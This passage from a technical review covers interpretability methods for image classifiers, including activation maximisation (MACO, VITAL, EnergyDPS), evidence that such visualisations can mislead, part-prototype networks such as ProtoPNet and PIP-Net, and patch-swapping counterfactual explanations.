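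To evaluate MACO, Fel and colleagues made 500 class images for each of three networks and had six other classifiers label them. VGG-16 gave the intended label to 90% of the images made for a ResNet, against 20% with the Fourier method. For a vision transformer, the figures were 50% and 30%. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the embeddings of two sets of images are more alike. By this measure, MACO's images were only slightly closer to real photographs than the Fourier method's, with distances of 242 and 258 for the vision transformer.

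When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops from their method, the average class score rose from about 5 to 8. Removing the noise as well raised it to nearly 12. The images became less plausible as the score rose, so every method in this family has to compromise between a high score and a natural-looking image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture may explain the network badly, since showing a spurious feature may require an unnatural image.

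### Image generators as priors

A generative prior can make the pictures far more realistic. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues maximised $a(G(z))$ by adjusting the input numbers $z$ of a trained generator $G$ instead of adjusting pixels, so the result always looks like something the generator would make.

The synthesised image then depends on the generator as well as the classifier. Suppose a classifier's ski-resort score depends only on snow, and the generator learned from photographs in which snow nearly always lies on mountains. The synthesised image will show mountains, and a viewer will wrongly conclude that the score depends on them.

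*DiG-IN* (2023) uses the network under study to guide a diffusion model. In one example, four neurons in a large ImageNet classifier all respond to some kind of water, and the generated images show subtle differences between them. This is a good use for synthetic images because one can easily test the differences they suggest by collecting photographs of each kind of water and comparing the four neurons' activations.

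### Matching the features of real photographs

Preferred inputs for recent networks often repeat one motif all over the picture, for example dozens of eyes, since each additional eye can raise the activation further. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) dropped maximisation for this reason in *VITAL*. Their program starts from noise and changes the image until its activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real reference images. The references are 50 random training photographs of the class or, for an internal unit, the 50 image patches that excite it most, each from a different photograph.

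The program compares the activations channel by channel. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 5, 1, 9 and 3 for the generated image and 2, 0, 1 and 7 for a reference. The program sorts both lists and pairs the values by rank, so 9 goes with 7, 5 with 2, 3 with 1, and 1 with 0. The average squared difference is 4.5, and its gradient can be used to change the pixels so that the difference shrinks. With several references, the program averages their sorted lists first.

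A channel that responds to eyes has high values at only a few positions in a photograph of a dog, so a picture full of eyes matches the photograph poorly. However, the comparison ignores where the high values occur. Görgün and colleagues say the matching loses local detail, which gave some of their synthesised animals, including a Persian cat, an unrealistic structure.

For internal units, they also multiply each activation by its relevance to the unit. Grass in bird photographs may excite many channels even if it does not affect a beak unit, and the weighting keeps that grass out of the synthesised image. When they tried the weighting on the class "agaric", a mushroom, the image showed only the cap and its colouring. They consider this more faithful to the network but harder for people to recognise, and their standard class images do not use the weighting.

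The VITAL paper compared its method with others, including DeepInversion, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. DeepInversion raises the class score while matching simpler statistics of the network's features. The results for ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Images | Correctly labelled by ResNet-50 | Correctly labelled by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
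| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

The CLIP column is the most informative because CLIP played no part in making the images. FID is less informative because it measures roughly what VITAL optimises, as Görgün and colleagues concede. MACO's figures also depend heavily on the settings. Görgün and colleagues made its images at 224 by 224 pixels, and at 1,024 by 1,024 the share that ResNet-50 labelled correctly fell to 2.1%. Fel and colleagues used 512 by 512 and a different version of ResNet, and in their tests other classifiers recognised most of the ResNet images. Görgün and colleagues also developed VITAL, a rival to MACO, which is a reason for caution about their comparison.

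A more basic concern is that VITAL uses 50 photographs of the class as references. Its picture of a dog may be recognisable because the references show dogs, and the network may not rely on everything in the picture. High accuracy shows that the picture contains enough to be classified correctly, but not that each visible part matters.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that hand-made penalties bias the resulting image. The image that maximises activation minus the weighted penalty, $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$, also maximises $e^{a(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}$, and the second factor works like an assumption about how common each image is. For example, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels amounts to assuming that smooth images are common. If the result is smooth, a viewer can't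 tell whether the unit responds more strongly to smooth images or the penalty produced the smoothness.

They also object to looking for a single best image, because the most probable outcome can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence will almost certainly never occur, and typical sequences contain about 60 heads. A preferred input can be extreme in the same way.

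Zhou and colleagues therefore ask how a unit's activation should change the mix of natural images. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image in that mix, they define a new mix

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. Of all mixes with at least a given average activation, this one departs least from natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table applies the formula to an invented snow unit and compares it with keeping every photograph whose activation exceeds 1.

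| Photographs | Activation | Natural share | Share with $\beta = 1$ | Share with $\beta = 2$ | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Some snow | 2 | 9% | 31.5% | 13.8% | 90% |
| Snowfield | 4 | 1% | 25.9% | 83.7% | 10% |

The threshold mostly keeps photographs that only just pass it, while the formula shifts gradually towards the strongest ones as $\beta$ grows.

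Their program, EnergyDPS, draws images from this new mix, using a diffusion model in place of $p$. At each denoising step, the diffusion model predicts what the finished image will look like, and the network under study computes the unit's activation for that prediction. The program then removes some noise as usual and adds a small change along the gradient of the activation. Neither network needs further training.

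Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a large vision network, using 100 randomly chosen directions from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce images that strongly activate a direction. They tuned all three methods to similar average activations, between 15 and 17. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On a second measure, EnergyDPS was only slightly ahead of DiffExplainer, at 6.78 against 6.75. Four people and two language models also rated the EnergyDPS images as the clearest.

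The automatic scores are weak evidence, because a diffusion model is built to produce attractive images and would score well even if those images revealed little about the unit. The activations are more important, because they show that EnergyDPS made its images realistic with very little loss of activation. Its images activated the directions to 16.2 on average, compared with 16.5 for MACO.

Researchers still disagree about which prior does less harm. Fel and colleagues avoid learned generators because these add their own biases to the image, while Zhou and colleagues reply in effect that a smoothness penalty does so too. Both are right, but people can more easily tell that smeared colours are artificial than that a diffusion model has added a mountain, which they can mistake for something the network responds to. A simple precaution is to generate a second set of images with $\beta = 0$,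 since whatever appears equally often in both sets probably comes from the diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues also accept that a prior of natural images may hide unnatural patterns to which the network responds.

EnergyDPS is also slower than optimisation and needs more memory.

### What to maximise, and how many images to show

To synthesise an image for a class, researchers usually maximise the class's score before softmax, because its probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. With two classes, scores of 2 and −3 give the first class a probability of 99.3%, and so do scores of 10 and 5. Maximising the probability may therefore mostly remove signs of the second class from the image. Zhu and Cangelosi choose the score for this reason.

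An image synthesised for an internal unit shows less than one synthesised for a class, but it can show the features from which the network builds its answer. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, Zhu and Cangelosi found edges and fine textures in the early layers, grids and spirals in the middle layers, and fur-like or eye-like patterns in the later layers. Maximising a convolutional unit's average response over all positions, instead of its response at a single position, tends to repeat the pattern across the image.

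If a neuron responds to both cellphones and rulers, maximising it may produce a picture of only one, or a blend that resembles neither. One can instead maximise a direction from a sparse autoencoder by using the corresponding entry of the autoencoder's code as $a(x)$.

A set of images gives more information than a single one. Running the same program from different random noise may produce only small variations on one picture, so researchers have looked for ways to force variety. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed making a separate image for each kind of input that excites a neuron. Görgün and colleagues sort the patches that excite a neuron into clusters and make an image for each cluster.

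Zhou and colleagues added a second objective that pulled the image towards a fixed text description. The activation of the chosen direction stayed between 16 and 18, while the match with the text rose from 4 to 41 and the content of the picture changed completely. Very different images can therefore activate a direction about equally, and the method could have displayed any of them.

### Does the picture reflect how the unit treats photographs?

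In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change the picture it produces for a unit without changing how the unit behaves on relevant real images. They made such a change in two ways.

One way uses a small detector $E$ that gives 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. Let $F$ be the activation of a feather unit, $D$ that of a donut unit, and $k$ a large constant. The new unit computes

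$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F + kE - k)$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first part is zero, the second equals $F$, and the unit responds to feathers. During activation maximisation, $E = 0$ and the unit's output equals $D$, so the program draws a donut. Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits for every class of Inception-V1, an older ImageNet network, so that activation maximisation for each class produced the picture of another. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

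The other way needs no detector. They added filters to a layer of ResNet-50 that stay inactive for photographs but respond to the much higher activations that synthetic images cause. The images synthesised for all 512 units in the layer were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both tricks require someone to alter the network on purpose. They matter to an auditor who receives a classifier from a company with something to hide, but they don't show that ordinary networks behave this way.

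### Comparing activations layer by layer

For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues devised a check. If a synthetic cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same units on the way to the last layer as photographs of cats do. They measured this with the rank correlation between the activations of two images in the same layer. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ that between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{syn}}$ that between synthetic images and photographs of the same class. The normalised similarity is

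$$\frac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

With correlations of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, for example, the value is 0.2. A value of 1 means the synthetic cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a pizza does.

They ran the check on Inception-V1, using the method of Olah and colleagues to make ten images for each of ten random classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. To see whether any unusual image would score as low, they also tested photographs from NINCO, a collection whose classes do not occur in ImageNet. These were much more similar to others of their own class in all but the last few layers, so unfamiliar content alone doesn't explain the result.

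This is serious evidence against that method on that network, but the low values may have more than one cause. The correlation appears to compare activations position by position, so a picture covered in cat faces could activate the right channels in the wrong places and get a low correlation. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much this matters. Geirhos and colleagues also note that other networks might give different results.

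### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues support their experiments with a proof that even knowing a unit's preferred input perfectly reveals little about how it responds to other inputs. For example, two units might each take two inputs between 0 and 1, as pixel values are, with weights (3, 4) for the first unit and (6, 1) for the second. Both reach their maximum of 7 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. At (1, 0), however, the first gives 3, closer to the minimum, and the second gives 6, closer to the maximum.

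The proof extends this to neural networks in general. Someone who knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the images that produce them, can't be sure of predicting its activation on other images any better than by always guessing the midpoint.

This may be a worst case, as training may rarely produce units that behave this way. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it does. People shown preferred inputs predict some units' responses better than chance, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that an observer cannot know in advance which units these will be.

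Another reply is that the method's proponents never meant it to be used alone. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that visualisation alone would not give a satisfactory understanding. They valued it because it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using it with real images to form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

One can quickly check any preferred input by comparing the activation it causes with those of real images. Görgün and colleagues did so for 90 internal units of ResNet-50, using the 50 photographs that excite each unit most. They report the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic image excites the unit more than a randomly chosen one of those photographs. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier method and MACO both aim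 to maximise activation, yet their images usually excited the unit less than the photographs did. Geirhos and colleagues had observed that synthetic images usually cause much higher activations than photographs do, so one should make this comparison for each unit and each choice of settings.

A synthesised picture can pass both checks and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would excite the unit strongly and resemble the photographs in every layer, but it would not show whether the unit responds to the cow or the grass. To find out, one has to show the network cows without grass and grass without cows.

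## Classifiers that decide by comparison with learned prototypes

A part-prototype network scores each class by how closely regions of the image match prototypes that it learned in training. ResNet-50 makes no such comparison, so researchers who use prototypes or near hits to explain its labels choose those pictures afterwards and have to check whether they fit the network's behaviour. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known part-prototype network, ProtoPNet, and trained it on photographs of 200 bird species. They argue that it is interpretable in a way that other networks are not, because it uses its explanations to classify.

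### From image regions to a class score

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network such as VGG-16. These layers turn the picture into a 7 by 7 grid of embeddings, each a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers representing one region. ProtoPNet keeps the 49 embeddings separate, whereas ResNet-50 would average them into one.

A prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance $d^2$ between the prototype and each region's embedding, and converts it into a similarity:

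$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is very small and keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. A squared distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of about 1.10, and a squared distance of 4 gives about 0.22. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so the score for a prototype of a bird's head does not depend on where the head appears or how many heads there are.

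The score of each class is a weighted sum of these similarities, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow has a similarity of 3.95 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.45 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. With these weights and only these two prototypes, the clay-colored sparrow would score 3.95 − 0.5 × 1.45, or about 3.2, and the Brewer's sparrow 1.45 − 0.5 × 3.95, or about −0.5. The actual network has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total.

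### How training places the prototypes

The first stage of training adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together while the final weights stay fixed. It minimises the ordinary classification error plus a clustering loss and a separation loss, each multiplied by a constant. For each training image, the clustering loss is the smallest squared distance between any region of the image and any prototype of the correct species. The separation loss is the negative of the smallest squared distance between any region and any prototype of another species. Lowering the clustering loss pulls at least one region towards a prototype of the correct species, and lowering the separation loss pushes all regions away from the prototypes of other species. Neither loss requires the ten prototypes of a species to differ from one another.

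After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any real picture. The second stage, called projection, replaces it with the embedding of the nearest region in the training images of its class, and that region serves as the prototype's picture. Projection can change the scores, but Chen and colleagues prove a limit on its effect under certain conditions, mainly that the prototypes move only a short way. A third stage adjusts only the final weights.

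To show where a match occurs, the program enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values.

### One set of prototypes for both scopes

The prototypes and their weights are global examples because they describe how the classifier turns region embeddings into labels in general. The best matches for one photograph, multiplied by their weights, explain its label. ProtoPNet adds these weighted matches to produce the label, whereas a nearest-prototype rule for ResNet-50 may disagree with the network, as explained earlier.

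In *Global and Local Explanations for Skin Cancer Diagnosis Using Prototypes*, Santiago, Correia and colleagues apply this design at two scales in a skin-lesion classifier trained on photographs covering eight diagnoses. One branch compares the embedding of the whole image with ten prototypes per diagnosis, and the other compares regions with ten more. A doctor would see similar past cases from the first branch and typical regions, such as those of a melanoma, from the second. The researchers call the whole-image prototypes "global" and the patch prototypes "local", but both kinds summarise the classifier and supply matches for individual decisions.

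Santiago and colleagues also changed the training to steer each prototype towards the centre of a cluster of images or regions from its class. When some diagnoses are rare, ProtoPNet's separation loss keeps pushing the rare prototypes away from images of common diagnoses and seldom pulls them towards images of their own diagnosis. With a DenseNet-169 as the underlying network, the new model reached a balanced accuracy of 75.0%, against 74.7% for an ordinary classifier and 55.2% for ProtoPNet. With a ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2%, 64.4% and 49.3%. Classifying by prototypes therefore need not reduce accuracy. They could also remove 35% of the prototypes on average with little loss of accuracy. They have not yet tested whether the pictures help doctors.

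### Decision trees and shared prototypes

ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each branching point tests whether the image contains a particular prototype. The tree is "soft", meaning that an image can partly follow both branches. If the match strength is 0.9, for example, 90% of the image's weight follows the "present" branch and 10% the "absent" branch. Anyone can trace the main path from the first test to the label. Species share the tests, so ProtoTree needs only about 10% as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, according to *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022). But the early tests have to serve many species, and the researchers found their prototypes barely relevant to the bird being classified.

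ProtoPool keeps the weighted sum but selects each class's prototypes from a shared pool. It also subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the grid from its highest similarity, which favours prototypes that match in only one place.

PIP-Net treats each channel of the underlying network as a prototype and has no separate prototype vectors, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025). At every position, softmax converts the channels' values into shares that add up to one. Values of 4, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounded), so the position belongs almost entirely to the first prototype. The network takes each channel's highest share over all positions and multiplies it by non-negative weights.

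Before PIP-Net learns labels, it trains on pairs of copies of the same image that have been altered, for instance in colour. One loss trains it to assign the same patch to the same prototype in both copies, and another prevents it from using only a few prototypes for everything. When it later trains with labels, it also learns to use few prototypes per class. If no prototype matches an image, PIP-Net can leave the image unlabelled.

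PIP-Net needs no projection because its prototypes are channels. It illustrates each prototype with the patches that activate its channel most, so these patches have the same weakness as other top-activating images.

### Prototypes for networks that already exist

All these designs require training a special network. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) reduce this work by training only a small addition, with about one million parameters, to an unchanged vision foundation model. A vision foundation model, such as DINOv2, is a network trained on a vast collection of images for use in many tasks. The addition, ProtoFM, compares the model's patch embeddings with prototypes, averages the few highest similarities for each prototype, and sums these averages with non-negative weights.

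Like PIP-Net, ProtoFM learns from two altered copies of each image. If $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the shares of a patch that belong to prototype $n$ in the two copies, one of its losses is

$$-\log \sum_n a_n b_n$$

With two prototypes, the loss is 0.20 when both copies have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.69 when both have shares of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.71 when one copy has 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9. Training therefore favors assignments that are both consistent and confident. Turbé and colleagues report competitive accuracy and better results than earlier prototype networks on a range of interpretability metrics. Their explanation starts from the patch embeddings and does not cover how the foundation model produces them.

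*ProDG* describes a method that explains an already trained classifier without changing its answers or searching any photographs. The classifier still computes ordinary weighted sums, so the prototypes are an explanation added afterwards. The method first rotates the embedding space so that each new channel responds, as far as possible, to one visual feature. Suppose a region activates two channels at 3 and 4, and the weights for a class are 2 and 1, so the region contributes 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. A rotation can change the activations to 5 and 0 and the weights to 2 and −1, which still gives 10. "Purity" is a channel's activation divided by the length of the region's activation vector, so the highest purity here rises from 0.8 to 1.

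The method then uses FLUX, a text-to-image model, to generate a picture for each channel. It starts with the class name whose images activate the channel most purely, then alternates between adjusting the rotation and adjusting the numerical form of the prompt to make the generated images purer. To explain a label, it selects the channels that add most to the class score and shows their generated images with boxes around the active parts.

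The researchers claim that the rotation mathematically guarantees faithfulness. It guarantees that every score stays the same, but not that FLUX's pictures show what the channels respond to in photographs. The researchers acknowledge that FLUX, like other generative priors, introduces a bias, and say that specialised fields would need their own generator.

### The user study of ProDG

The researchers tested ProDG with an online questionnaire that used ImageNet images and bird photographs. In the one task with right and wrong answers, participants saw an image and had to pick its prototypes over those made for other classes. On ImageNet, they were right 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% with EPIC and 59% with InfoDisent, two methods that cut prototypes out of real photographs. They did worse on birds, whose species look much alike.

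These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers do not report how many people took part. If guessing is right half the time, the published p-values imply roughly 80 answers for ProDG but more than 500 for EPIC, so the percentages may not come from the same participants. The task also mostly measures whether people can recognize resemblance. Someone who sees a tortoise can pick the tortoise-like pictures without learning anything about the classifier.

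Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the classifier's decision. ProDG came first with an average rank of 1.85, followed by InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. The researchers report a significant difference between ProDG and InfoDisent but none between ProDG and EPIC. These results cannot both be correct, because their test applies the same threshold to every difference in average rank, and ProDG differs more from EPIC than from InfoDisent.

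### Similar embeddings and similar pictures

In ProtoPNet, only the steps after the embedding are simple enough to follow, so "this looks like that" explains a label only if regions with similar embeddings also look similar to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed on the bird data that regions can have similar embeddings but look different to people, or look similar but have different embeddings.

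The first experiment started with a correctly labelled photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. A program then changed the pixel values in the relevant patches by at most 3% of their range, too little for people to see, to raise the prototype's similarity to another part of the bird and lower its similarity to the head. The network still gave the right label, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before.

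In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 species alone. The trained network's matches looked sensible on compressed test images of the first group, but when it was given the uncompressed versions of the same photographs, which look nearly identical, the similarities fell sharply and accuracy dropped. The network had learned to use traces of compression to recognise these species, yet its prototypes appeared to show ordinary parts of birds.

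The first result requires deliberate tampering, and Hoffmann and colleagues say it is not very surprising, because neural networks are known to have this weakness. The second could happen by accident whenever images of different classes come from different cameras or hospitals. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

Prototypes can reveal a shortcut that people can see. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, describes a PIP-Net trained on images of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. One of its prototypes clearly showed these patches. A doctor could recognise that shortcut at once, but would not notice one based on traces of image compression.

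### Imprecise boxes and repeated prototypes

ProtoPNet's boxes can also point to the wrong place. A 7 by 7 grid divides a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, but the embedding at each position depends on a much larger area. ProtoPNet ignores this when it enlarges the similarity map to draw a box. Prototypical Relevance Propagation instead traces the similarity back through the network to individual pixels. For one prototype of a red-breasted merganser, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that this method highlighted the beak, while ProtoPNet's box showed the back of the head.

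The same prototype may also match different things in different images. In a ProtoPNet trained on 30 ImageNet classes, a prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and the whole vehicle in test photographs. Small changes to an image can also change which prototypes it matches. After Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of its three closest prototypes belonged to other species.

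Many prototypes are also redundant. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck, and two for the merganser showed background. Neither of ProtoPNet's extra losses prevents this. Elhadri and colleagues add that repeating the training can produce different prototypes, so a set of prototypes describes one trained network and not the best way to recognise a species.

### What automatic metrics found

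Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four data sets with 22 metrics, 13 of them new. Most of the metrics measure one of the following:

- **Coverage:** whether a prototype's similarity stays the same when noise is added outside its highlighted region. A fall from 4 to 3 counts as a change of 25%.
- **Stability:** whether matches stay the same under slight changes in brightness, blur, noise or compression.
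- **Distinctness:** whether different prototypes match different places and have different embeddings.
- **Consistency:** whether a prototype keeps matching the same part of the object.
- **Size:** how many prototypes the network uses, and how many are active for one image.

The table gives some of the results for the bird data. A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than 10% of the highest similarity for that image.

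| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes used | Active per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet after pruning | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

An explanation that shows ProtoPNet's two or three best matches leaves out more than a thousand active prototypes. But most of these have almost no effect on the chosen species, because 99.3% of the final weights are practically zero. About 14 prototypes per species remain, few enough for a patient person to inspect. Some of their weights are negative, so part of the evidence for one species is that the bird does not resemble another.

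Pruning is meant to remove prototypes that show background. ProtoPNet's accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points after pruning, which Schlinge and colleagues take as evidence that it relied on such prototypes. But the fall is smaller than the variation between their training runs, so it could be due to chance.

PIP-Net did best overall, with the most distinct and most stable prototypes. Its stability comes partly from its training, which uses much the same kinds of alteration as the test. It did less well on consistency, where all three networks scored low. PIP-Net's inventors had reported better results with a related measure, but they used only the ten training images closest to each prototype, while Schlinge and colleagues used the whole test set. A prototype can therefore look like a clear concept in its closest matches but match several different parts in other images.

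All three networks were 5 to 10% less accurate on birds and cars than in the original papers, partly because Schlinge and colleagues used simpler settings to make the comparison fair. PIP-Net, for example, had a grid of 7 by 7 positions instead of 28 by 28. Better-trained versions might have more consistent prototypes.

Consistency is also hard to measure on the bird data because the annotations give only a single point for each body part, so researchers have to guess its extent by drawing a fixed-size box around the point. Turbé and colleagues instead used FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with exact outlines of the beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. These metrics do not measure whether people would agree that two regions look alike, which the HIVE experiments tested directly.

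### Proposed remedies

Several methods try to show what a match is based on. ProtoConcepts shows several image regions for each prototype, so that a viewer can look for what they have in common. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture. Nauta and colleagues leave the network unchanged and measure how much a prototype's similarity falls when they alter one visual property, such as colour. This is the most direct test of the three, but it can only reveal properties that someone thought to alter. It would expose the compression shortcut only if someone altered compression.

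In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed patches are too rigid for object parts of different sizes. Their network, PCMNet, instead learns which positions belong to the same part, such as a car's grille. It then clusters the examples of each part within a class and scores an image by its similarity to the cluster centres. However, PCMNet also adds features from outside these parts directly to the class scores, so the clusters account for only part of each score, unlike the prototypes in ProtoPNet.

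People can also correct the prototypes. With ProtoPDebug, users mark those that show background or another shortcut, and further training penalises the network for learning them again. This works only if users can tell what a prototype represents. Elhadri and colleagues warn that feedback can lower accuracy when the network relies on features that are useful but unfamiliar to people.

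## Generating counterfactual images for one decision

A counterfactual image shows a change that would have given a photograph another label, whereas a prototype match shows what the photograph has in common with a class. For example, a smiling face might be redrawn with a closed mouth, so that the classifier labels it "not smiling". Researchers make these images by copying in parts of real photographs or by steering an image generator. Changing the label is easy, but it is much harder to make a change that shows what the classifier relies on.

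### The objective

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the task as a search with two conditions:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < 0 \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the counterfactual. The score $f$ is positive for the original label and negative for the target label, $d$ is a distance between images, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images. The counterfactual should be the closest image to the original that looks realistic and has the target label.

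No program can search all realistic images, so most methods minimise a sum of penalties instead:

$$L(x') = \lambda_c L_{\text{class}}(x') + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}(x, x') + \lambda_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert_1$$

The first penalty is small when the classifier gives the target label a high probability. The second uses a pretrained network to measure how different the two images look, and the third adds up the differences between their pixels. If $\lambda_c$ is too small, the label doesn't change, but too large a value changes the image more than necessary. A common solution is to start with a small value and raise it until the label changes.

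### Why the search needs a generative prior

A program that can change any pixel will usually produce an adversarial example, for the same reason that plain activation maximisation produces faint speckle. The classifier gives the new image the target label, and the image is extremely close to the original, but it explains nothing to a person.

A generative prior prevents most of this by restricting the search to images that a generator would produce. With a diffusion model, for example, the program can pass the classifier's gradient through the denoising steps, which suppress changes that don't correspond to differences between natural images. Bender and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of a grey square on a grey background. They checked each counterfactual on a second network trained to imitate the classifier. The label changes also occurred on the second network in 96.1% of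 cases with the diffusion model, compared with 41.4% without it.

However, the generator may add details of its own to the explanation, such as mountains in a synthesised ski resort. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) measured this effect in a diffusion model. The researchers added noise to photographs of faces and removed it without any guidance from the classifier, and 8.6% of the labels changed.

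### Swapping regions between two photographs

One can avoid a generator altogether by taking the new content from a real photograph of the target class. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, did this with a VGG-16 trained on 200 bird species. The method takes the network's 7 by 7 grids of embeddings for the input and for a photograph from the target species, called the distractor, and proceeds as follows:

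1. Replace one cell of the input's grid with one cell of the distractor's grid.
2. Run the rest of the network on the changed grid and record the probability of the target species.
3. Try this for every pair of cells, which makes 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps, and keep the best.
4. Repeat with the remaining cells until the label changes.

The cells can come from different positions, so a beak on the left of one photograph can replace a beak on the right of the other. The search is greedy, so it may make more swaps than necessary. Goyal and colleagues also tried a faster version that finds each swap by gradient ascent, and it found the same best swap in about 80% of cases.

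The label changed after an average of 7.4 swaps, about 15% of the grid, when the target species was chosen at random, and after 5.3 when the species had similar features. The choice of distractor photograph within a species mattered fairly little, since the best swap changed the same cell of the input in 78% of comparisons between distractors of the same species, compared with 42% for distractors of different species. This is reassuring, because an explanation of "why not a cormorant?" should depend on the species and not on one photograph of it.

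People see two photographs with a box on each, and sometimes a composite in which one patch covers the other. The composite only approximates what changed the label, because the classifier processes a grid with exchanged embeddings instead, and each embedding depends on a larger area of the photograph than its own square. Some swaps also make no sense to a person. In one example, the best swap replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. In an experiment covered later, Goyal and colleagues still found the pictures useful for teaching people to recognise birds.

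Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, addressed such mismatches by favouring swaps between the same body parts. A second network, trained without labels, gives each cell an embedding in which beaks lie near beaks and wings near wings. For cell $i$ of the input and cell $j$ of the distractor, with embeddings $u_i$ and $u'_j$, the match score is

$$m_{ij} = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot u'_j / \tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_i \cdot u'_k / \tau}}$$

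The program then picks the swap that maximises the logarithm of the target probability plus 0.4 times the logarithm of $m_{ij}$. A smaller value of the constant $\tau$ makes the matching stricter. If a distractor had only two cells, with products of 0.9 and 0.5, the better match would score 0.98 with the paper's value of $\tau = 0.1$ but only 0.60 with $\tau = 1$.

Vandenhende and colleagues also let the program take cells from several distractors, which helps when the relevant part is hidden in one of them. To save time, it runs the classifier only on the 10% of swaps with the best match scores. On the bird photographs, the share of swaps between matching body parts rose from 8.3% to 35.3%, and the average number of swaps fell from 5.5 to 3.9. The tenfold speedup the paper reports over the older method applies only when both search several distractors. With a single distractor, the older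 method took 0.81 seconds per image, compared with 1.15 seconds for the new one with several.

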